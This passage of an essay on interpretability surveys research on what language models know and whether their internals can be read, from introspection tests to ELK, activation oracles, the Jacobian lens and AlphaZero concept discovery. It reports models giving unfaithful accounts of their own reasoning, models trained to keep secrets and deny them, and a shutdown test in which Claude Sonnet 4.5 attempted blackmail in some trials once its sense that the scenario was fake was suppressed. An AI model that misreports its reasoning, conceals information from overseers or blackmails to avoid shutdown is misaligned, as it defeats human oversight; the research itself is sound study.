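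A network with state-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, for example that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also follow changes, as in Beckmann and Queloz's example of Othello-GPT's board. A network with principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz find this in the modular addition network, which replaced a long list of memorised sums with one compact method that also works for sums the network has never seen.

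Whether this is understanding depends on what else we require. The network uses a correct rule that unifies all the sums, but it cannot state the rule, give a reason for it or notice that it also applies to clocks. Beckmann and Queloz accept part of this. They call the network's understanding "crystallized", because the circuit doesn't change after training, and distinguish it from the "fluid" ability to discover a new principle for a new kind of problem. Their tiers are useful to an observer mainly because each requires different evidence. An observer who finds a feature for Marie Curie still has to show that the network connects it with being a physicist, and then that this connection isn't just one entry in a list.

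Beckmann and Queloz also warn that large models seldom rely on a single mechanism. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely. Another responds to the name, makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives. Othello-GPT combines its internal board with many narrow rules, and it seems to rely less on the board in the last moves of a game, when simpler rules are good enough.

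A bad mechanism can also override a good one. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is valid from its form alone. But other mechanisms in the same model respond to whether the statements are plausible, and they can outweigh the circuit when a valid argument has absurd premises. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should be slow to trust a language model even if it performs well and contains a good circuit. This is a fair warning about relying on a model in new situations, but it matters less for a claim that a model knows one fact. A model that gets "basketball" from two pathways may know what Michael Jordan plays as well as a model that uses only one, just as people often remember something in more than one way.

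### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition shows this mixture. Researchers at Anthropic traced how the model answers 36 + 59 and found that it works out the size of the sum and its last digit along separate pathways. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another detects that the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and uses something like a memorised table to get a last digit of 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

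The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn to add this way, and the method does give 95, but the researchers found no carrying inside the model. The reply was partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. However, the tens came from an estimate that the reply left out.

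The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training shaped the pathways because they produced correct sums, while the model learned its explanation from texts in which people explain their arithmetic. Nothing in this process would make the explanation match the pathways. The explanation was wrong as a report of what had happened inside the model, but it might still have been a reasonable reply. Someone who asks "how did you get that?" about a sum often wants to know why the answer is right, and the model gave a good reason.

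Polanyi's subjects who could not say which syllables came before a shock were in a similar position, but had no explanation to offer. Here the observer knows something about the system that the system does not report. She also has some reason to think the pathways are real, because the part that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model has to add a 6 and a 9 elsewhere, such as in a journal citation, where it can work out the year from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers swapped this part for the one that handles two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

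Language models also fail to report influences on their answers in other settings. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

### Does a model have access to its own states?

People are supposed to know their own minds in a way that nobody else can, and in *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether language models do too. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself better, even when the second was generally more capable. It still predicted itself accurately after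 the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour.

This shows that the first model had information that was missing from the records, but not that it observed anything in itself. If you ask a friend what she would order in a certain restaurant, she can decide what she would like without examining her mind. The model may likewise have predicted its choice by running through much of the process that would have produced it. Its advantage was also only over an observer who had seen only its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights could predict the model perfectly by running the copy, apart from any randomness in how it picks its words.

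*Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a study in which Song and colleagues asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A more direct test is to put something into the model and ask whether it notices. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which appeared in October 2025. He sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

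- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The dependence must be internal. A model that keeps mentioning bread and then concludes that it has bread on its mind has only read its own output.
- The model must register the state *as* a state of its own. If someone stimulates a model to say "love" and it says "I am thinking about love", it may simply have finished a sentence.

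Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a certain word, and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that stood for the word. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. Experimenters know the right answer in such a test because they added the pattern themselves.

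Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models Lindsey tested, noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. It often mentioned an injected thought before it had written anything related to the word, so it cannot have inferred the thought from its own text. To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

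At these success rates, an experimenter can learn much from a "yes" but little from a "no". Suppose she injects a thought in half of all trials, and the model outputs "yes" in 20% of those and never in the others. Every "yes" is then correct, but after a "no", the chance that she injected a thought is still 44%, compared with 50% before she asked. The results also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

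In another of Lindsey's experiments, he made the model appear to have answered with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for choosing it. The model apparently used its earlier state to decide whether it had meant the word, which is a kind of access to that state, but it made up the reason, as with the carried 1.

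### The replications of 2026

Later experiments also found that models can often detect an injection, but researchers disagree about how much this shows. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with large open-source models, which could detect an injection even when they could not identify what had been injected. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and wrong guesses came sooner than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without regard to its content.

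The model might be responding to the prompt rather than detecting something in itself, because the injection could make the prompt's text seem unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) mentions evidence that models cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. If so, a model that outputs "I notice an injected thought" may be correctly detecting something odd but unable to tell where it is.

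*Latent Introspection* also found that a model's answers can understate what it has registered. The open models it tested normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, but the injection changed the probabilities behind their answers. This signal became weaker in the last layers before the output. As with the answers that Gekhman and colleagues found with a probe, an observer learns more from the numbers than from the reply.

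Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), are more favourable to Lindsey's interpretation. They found that detection worked across varied prompts, with no false alarms. It was strongest when the model played the assistant character it learns after its initial training on text. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who used a small amount of extra training to get models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, including some that were not in that training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) had already done something similar with a model of only 7 billion weights.

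Such training makes the reports more useful but less like a person's knowledge of her own mind. Researchers decide what the model should report and correct it until it does, much as they would train a probe. The trained model contains a probe of its own activations that answers in English. It may be accurate about injected concepts and still wrongly report that it carried the 1 when adding, because nobody has trained it to report how it adds.

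An explanation of a system can therefore include facts that the system does not know about itself or cannot report. The modular addition network could not output anything about frequencies, since its only possible outputs are the numbers from 0 to 112. But a system can also have answers that someone with the explanation lacks. A person who understands every step of the circuit will probably still have to work out 87 + 94 modulo 113 on paper, while the network produces the answer at once.

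## Can a network's internal states be translated into statements people understand?

The researchers who explained how a network does modular addition could put each step into words because they had the words "angle", "cosine" and "sum". A larger network may compute with states that nobody has named. To learn what it knows, an observer would have to turn its activations into statements and check that the statements are right.

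*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why translating a network's internal states into statements people understand is hard even with full access to the internals. Latent knowledge is what a model has learned but does not reliably appear in its output.

### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The building has so many anti-theft devices that nobody can operate them all, so an AI system does. The system includes a predictor, a network that takes the camera's recent video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out actions that lead to those videos.

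Some plans lead to a good video even though the diamond is missing. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. Suppose the screen later tears and the predictor's video includes the tear. Christiano and colleagues would say that the predictor knows about the screen, because it could hardly have predicted the tear otherwise. They think the clearest sign that a model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts an event's effects while answering that the event didn't happen.

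To get at this knowledge, they consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers correctly when they cannot tell what happened.

### Two reporters with the same record

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator uses only the actions and videos to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

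Suppose people label all 10,000 scenes in the training set correctly. Both reporters then match every label. Their answers differ only on scenes like the one with the screen, where the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is on the pedestal. If people instead mislabel 50 of the training scenes, the simulator will reproduce their mistakes and still match every label, while the translator will match only 9,950, so training would favour the wrong reporter.

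A truth probe that had learned to detect scientific acceptance would have the same fault. Reading the predictor's weights does not immediately help, because the observer still has to find out which of its states correspond to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare her to someone whom aliens have given the code that simulates our universe. She could run it step by step and watch herself on the screen, but she would still have to find the parts of the code that correspond to people and tables. They think the right correspondence might be obvious once found, but they want a procedure that would recognise it for any predictor.

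### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for such a procedure by playing a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a possible predictor for which that training would produce the simulator or something similar. The predictor can be very unlikely, because the method is meant to still work for systems much more capable than people.

| Remedy | Why it might produce the translator | Counterexample |
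|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and labels the scenes herself | She knows about tricks that they miss | A reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks for every trick people could think of |
| AI assistants teach people more science before they label scenes | People can judge harder scenes | Training may give the predictor knowledge that science could reach only with far more computation |
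| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | They would have the predictor's advantages | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Prefer simple reporters | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complicated than simulation |
| Prefer fast reporters | A translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done | The training scenes may be easy for a simulator too |
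| Penalise reporters that wait for the predicted video | A translator needs only the earlier steps | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what will happen |
| Prefer reporters that work with few predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator can memorise its predictor and output nonsense for any other |
| Penalise answers that do not fit together across scenes | A simulator treats each scene separately | A bad reporter can also learn to look consistent |

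In the counterexample about the predicted video, a cautious thief first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has altered the camera, the predictor can already work out that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could therefore save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that people will believe this.

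Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* adds the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers would depend on the state without describing what the state represents.

These counterexamples show that the remedies aren't guaranteed to work, not that they would fail on a particular network. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks reason less tidily than the predictors in their examples, but they expect this to make the problem harder, if anything. They are most hopeful about preferring fast reporters, because someone might find training scenes on which translation is quicker. In 2021 they expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution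 or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

Work in 2025 and 2026 on reading models' internals has been more experimental. Researchers train a fact into a model, train the model not to state it, and check whether a tool can recover it. This is real progress over asking about scenes anyone can judge. But the researchers can score the answers only because they planted the fact, so they still have to assume that the tool will work as well when nobody knows the answer.

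### A log of beliefs and goals

A reporter is useful only to someone who thinks of the right question. The running list of beliefs and goals that Chalmers proposes would need no questions, because it would record them as they arise. He calls this thought logging. His sample log, for a program playing chess, goes roughly like this:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | To win this game |
| Judgement, credence 0.8 | If the queen moves to f8, I will win |
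| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | The queen moves to f8 |

Credence is degree of belief, so the program treats the move as 80% likely to win. Each line needs both an attitude and a content, because a system may treat the same content as a fact or as a goal.

No log could list every attitude, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the Moon is cheese, and such examples are endless. Chalmers would therefore record only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. He would also like the log to give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it. Such a log for the SmartVault would include the judgement that the diamond is gone, even if nobody had asked.

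Chalmers expects this kind of translation to take decades, but some researchers can already read simple propositions from a network. He describes work by Feng and colleagues on a model that is given text about people and where they live. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third finds which name goes with which country, using a part of the activations where paired items have matching values. Together, the probes produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". However, the method finds only the kinds of statement its probes were made for.

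### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody specified beforehand. It is a small network that receives another network's activations and learns to output the same activations again. In between, it has to describe them using a very large set of units, nearly all of which must be zero at any time. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder learns directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and finds amounts f₁, f₂ and so on such that

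x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

with only a few of the amounts above zero. A single unit of the original network usually takes part in representing many things. The hope is that each direction stands for just one.

Chalmers discusses an autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues applied to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The largest version had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own unit. The match with human concepts was sometimes loose. For example, other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

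Researchers could run an autoencoder while a model works and record which features are active for each word. Chalmers thinks this would be a step towards thought logging, but it would mostly be a log of concepts. If "kill" and "humans" were both active, the log would not show how the model combined them into a proposition. The autoencoder also could not have a separate unit for every proposition. Comparing the sizes of 10,000 cities, as in "London is bigger than Paris", already gives nearly 100 million propositions, about three times the number of units in the autoencoder.

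Some features might stand for whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or for attitudes such as uncertainty. Others may not be concepts. One feature is active when the model flatters people, but a person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery. Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with something like Feng's probes to find out which concepts belong together.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

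Language models already produce whole sentences, so another approach is to train one to describe activations. Pan and colleagues introduced this in 2024 under the name LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied material and tested them on tasks unlike their training. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will describe. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and the researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's own activations at those symbols:

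h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the activation to be explained, and the bars denote length. The formula makes the added part as long as h, so it can't be too small to matter or so large that it overwhelms everything else.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the activations came from a conversation in which the model was told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about those instructions. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive or a statement was true. In the third, it received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicted the tokens just before or after them. The third kind needs no human labels, so any text can supply more examples.

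The tests used models trained to keep secrets. Twenty played Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without using it. Others tailored their answers to a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. A third kind followed coded instructions without revealing them. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models fine-tuned in this way, and nobody could have worked out the secrets from the prompts alone.

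On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On the coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. The oracle's figures are for the better of two wordings of each question, and the researchers used separate prompts to choose the wording. On one of the three tasks, a method that did not look inside the model did better than the oracle. The best version of that method had the model complete a message that began with words like "The secret is".

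The oracle's score of 21% on Taboo is low but still informative, because it had thousands of words to choose from. But an observer who did not know the word could not tell from one answer whether it was right, since wrong answers can be as fluent as right ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a good answer can also mislead, because an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. Given a positive film review, the oracle would correctly say that the review is positive, but this would not show that the other model represented it as positive. The human simulator similarly answers from the video rather than from the predictor's knowledge of the room.

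The Taboo test guards against this, since the reconstructed prompt would not contain the secret. An observer can also give the oracle activations from an unrelated text. If its answer stays the same, the answer must have come from the question. Asking the same thing in several ways is another check, although the same mistake may recur. If the oracle's answer is "moon", a better check is to alter the activations that seem responsible and see whether the model's hints change.

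*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes to improve oracles' answers by training them on better conversations, including text that the model under study wrote, and by giving them stronger activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can have blind spots for specific concepts, so an oracle may miss a concept that is present in the activations. It compares oracles trained the same way, except that their activations came from either an ordinary model or one that had learned to play Taboo.

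### Words a model is disposed to output

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read concepts from a model without training another model to describe them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would change the words the model is likely to output, now or later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to separate a general disposition to use a word from whatever the model happens to be doing in one text:

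J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns the result into a score for every word or piece of a word the model can produce, and the observer reads the highest-scoring words.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Partway through the network, "spider" appeared in the lens, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, changing nothing else, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

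Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "ant" direction simply contains a bit of "6" by comparing the effect of exchanging the middle step with that of exchanging the answer directly. Exchanging the middle step had its effect earlier in the network, so the model must have used that step before computing the answer. The model can also use the same direction to answer different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", questions about the capital, the language and the continent could all get answers that fit China. Over a wider range of subjects, though, this worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger exchange.

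They use the name J-space for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations but has a disproportionately large effect on the model's answers. In one experiment, they split a model's representation of an unstated middle step into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the outside part changed it in 28%. When they swapped the outside part but held the inside part fixed, the answer changed in only 6% of trials, so most of the outside part's effect had evidently passed through the J-space.

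Gurnee and colleagues compare this with global workspace theory, which holds that people can report and reason with a piece of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe an image that comes to mind but not how her brain adjusts her posture. The comparison is about what information does, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, also says that the findings do not show whether Claude has experiences.

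The lens sometimes reveals what a model leaves out of its reply. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web and received invented results about Anthropic. It ignored them in its reply, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while it was reading them. This resembles the SmartVault, where the system registers the tampering but its output omits it. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never tried blackmail in 180 trials, and in 71% of them it said the situation was a test. After the researchers removed "fake", "fictional" and similar directions, it said this in only 3% of trials and tried blackmail in 13.

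The second test also helps distinguish concepts from beliefs. The word "fake" in a readout could mean that the model treats the situation as fake or that it is only considering the possibility. The first reading is more plausible because the model sometimes acted as if the threat were real once the direction was removed. But an observer couldn't have learned this from the readout alone, so she has to run such an experiment for each case.

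### What the lens misses

A model can also use information through routes other than the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who read only the lens after the swap would have been wrong about what information guided the writing.

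In another case, the lens did not show information the model was using. When a model continues a text whose lines all have about the same width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has used. The model broke the lines at about the right place while the lens showed no numbers. The count entered the J-space only when the model was asked how long a line was. It answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers swapped the forties for the sixties, its answer became 65, but the same swap had no effect on where it broke lines.

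When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, across a wide enough band of layers, the model failed almost every question that required an unstated middle step. It could still answer multiple-choice exam questions and judge whether a text was positive. They suggest that flexible reasoning uses the J-space while routine processing can bypass it. If so, a harmful habit that had become routine might bypass it too. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

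The readouts can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how these fit together, a weakness Chalmers also found in autoencoders. Since the lens works with single tokens, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may be scattered over many. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts and do not know whether these contain noise or something they fail to recognise.

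Christiano and colleagues raised the further worry in 2021 that, as models become harder to understand, it may become unclear whether their words express what they represent or only predict what a person would say. The lens was not trained on human labels, so it was not rewarded for imitating the people who wrote them. But it finds directions that correspond to words, and the model learned to use words from people. If the model represented a theft in a way that never made words like "stolen" more likely in its output, the lens would not find that representation.

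### Old words and new ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful about such cases. They argue that a network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. A network that handles new examples well must have learned some of the world's regularities. This gives it a structure that we can describe more briefly than by listing all its answers, just as an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's movements.

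They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. The Clock, for example, would be an unfaithful explanation of a network that uses the Pizza, even for sums on which both give the right answer. This standard is definite only once the observer has decided how to match steps with activations, and the many interpretations of the XOR network showed how much freedom she can have in that choice.

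An explanation can be faithful without being understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They therefore also need to assume that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They present this assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it. They may be right, but that would not be evidence that the conjecture is true.

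Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that human vocabulary lacks words for some machine concepts and that people will have to make new ones. This contradicts the optimistic view only if "understandable" means understandable in the words we have now. Physicists had to coin the word "quark", and people can learn what it means. Chalmers likewise expects that a thought log may need new notation for propositions that no existing sentence expresses. The optimistic view would face a real objection if people could not learn some machine concepts, perhaps because each one depends on thousands of unrelated details.

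Activation oracles would have particular trouble with concepts that English has no word for. An oracle that answers in ordinary English has to use the nearest word, even if the network's concept differs from that word's meaning in important cases. Tests with secrets such as "moon" would not reveal this problem, because English has a word for every right answer in those tests.

Neither autoencoders nor the lens can yet show how common it is for a network to have concepts that people lack. If half of an autoencoder's features have no clear interpretation, some may stand for such concepts, but others may be by-products of the method. Researchers could test this by naming a feature and showing people examples of when it is active. If people can then predict its activity in new examples, they have learned something of the concept; otherwise, the name only identifies where the feature is. In a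 similar spirit, researchers have tried to teach chess players concepts from the program AlphaZero.

Even with good new words for the predictor's concepts, the owner of the diamond may not know whether it is on the pedestal. Suppose the predictor divides up the world better than we do, and she learns to divide it up the same way. She can then follow the predictor's reasoning about the vault, but to find out whether her diamond is there, she still has to connect the new words with the old ones.

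## Can people learn from a model's internals something they did not know?

Researchers who read "moon" or "spider" from a language model already knew the right answer. Sharkey and colleagues hope to learn something new. They argue that if an AI system outperforms the tools scientists have designed for a task, it probably represents something about the world that we don't know yet, and that we could learn it by studying the representation.

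A system can also do better than people without knowing anything they don't. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues mention in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) that the system may just have more computing power, or may reason in new ways from familiar knowledge. They studied AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Chess suits the question because people have written about it for centuries, so what people know about it is fairly clear.

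### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero has two parts, a network and a search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations before the program moves.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether the network had learned concepts that human players use, although it had never seen a human game. They wrote each concept as a function of the position, such as one that gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 concepts themselves and took others, such as king safety, from the conventional chess engine Stockfish. They then trained linear probes for these concepts at every layer and at many stages of training.

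The probes could detect many of the concepts, often only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also worked out how much each kind of piece contributed to the network's estimate of who would win. These values were close to those beginners learn.

This method can't find a concept that nobody has thought of, because someone has to write a function for the concept before training the probe. McGrath and colleagues saw signs that their list of concepts was incomplete. For many concepts, the probe's accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing things not on the list. The researchers also split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

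In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in another strong chess network. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but we cannot tell from low accuracy what the network represents instead.

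McGrath and colleagues did learn something from the probes' mistakes. In the 12 positions where a probe most overrated White's chances compared with Stockfish, Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. They suggest that the network had learned to look slightly ahead, which Stockfish does through its search rather than its formula. But this is a discovery about AlphaZero and would not help anyone play chess. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could go beyond finding human knowledge and "learn something new".

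### Looking for concepts without labels

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a vector with one number for each activation in a layer and as many zeros as possible.

They found these vectors by using AlphaZero's search. For any position, the search produces a sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates as worse. If the preferred sequence follows a plan, something connected with the plan should be more strongly present in the activations along that sequence than along the others. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for the v that makes

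|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible while satisfying

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

after every move t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a worse one. (Some further condition has to rule out a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality.)

Suppose a layer had only three activations. If the first was always higher along the preferred sequence while the other two varied without pattern, the method would give the first a positive weight and the other two a weight of zero. For plans that work by preventing something, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality, so the weighted sum had to be lower along the preferred sequence. They ignored pairs of sequences that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily.

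They looked for concepts in two layers where the network's activations covered more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for human games, based on 17,184 positions from each. At layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain patterns missing from human ones, but an extra direction may not correspond to a useful idea.

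### Choosing what to teach

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training by using positions in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker one.

They then tested whether they could teach each concept to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it to copy the teacher's moves in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on these positions learned much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so they probably learned something broader than one concept.

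The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in human games, and then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they used. The score compares AlphaZero with what people play, which isn't quite the same as what they know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely get a chance to use it.

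The teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for a different set of three or four concepts. The players first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept. They then studied the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

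In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

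All four players did better in the third phase than in the first.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.)

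### Could practice explain the gain?

The results are encouraging, but four people is a very small sample. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16.

When the results are grouped by concept instead of by player, scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. This is hard to reconcile with their counts and average gain, which imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if we calculate it across concepts in the usual way. The gain would then be less than three times its standard error, which is still evidence of an improvement but much weaker.

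Even if the improvement is real, the concepts may not have caused it. The players may instead have learned what sort of answer to expect. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and AlphaZero often plays a quiet move that looks strange to people. A player who noticed this could score better on new puzzles without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think such experienced players would be less susceptible. Practice alone is a less likely explanation, since a world champion has already solved thousands of puzzles and a dozen more should make little difference.

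A control group could have tested this explanation. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the student networks, training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they don't report one for the grandmasters. If players who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions had improved as much, the concepts would have added nothing. Such a group would have been hard to find, because there are few world champions and each puzzle takes them a long time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

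### What the players studied

The grandmasters studied positions and moves, as chess students normally do, and much as Polanyi's player gets to know a master's mind by replaying his games. The concept vectors helped by selecting which positions to study together. The grandmasters never saw the vectors, and reading one would not have helped them, since a vector from layer 19 is a list of 16,384 numbers, mostly zeros.

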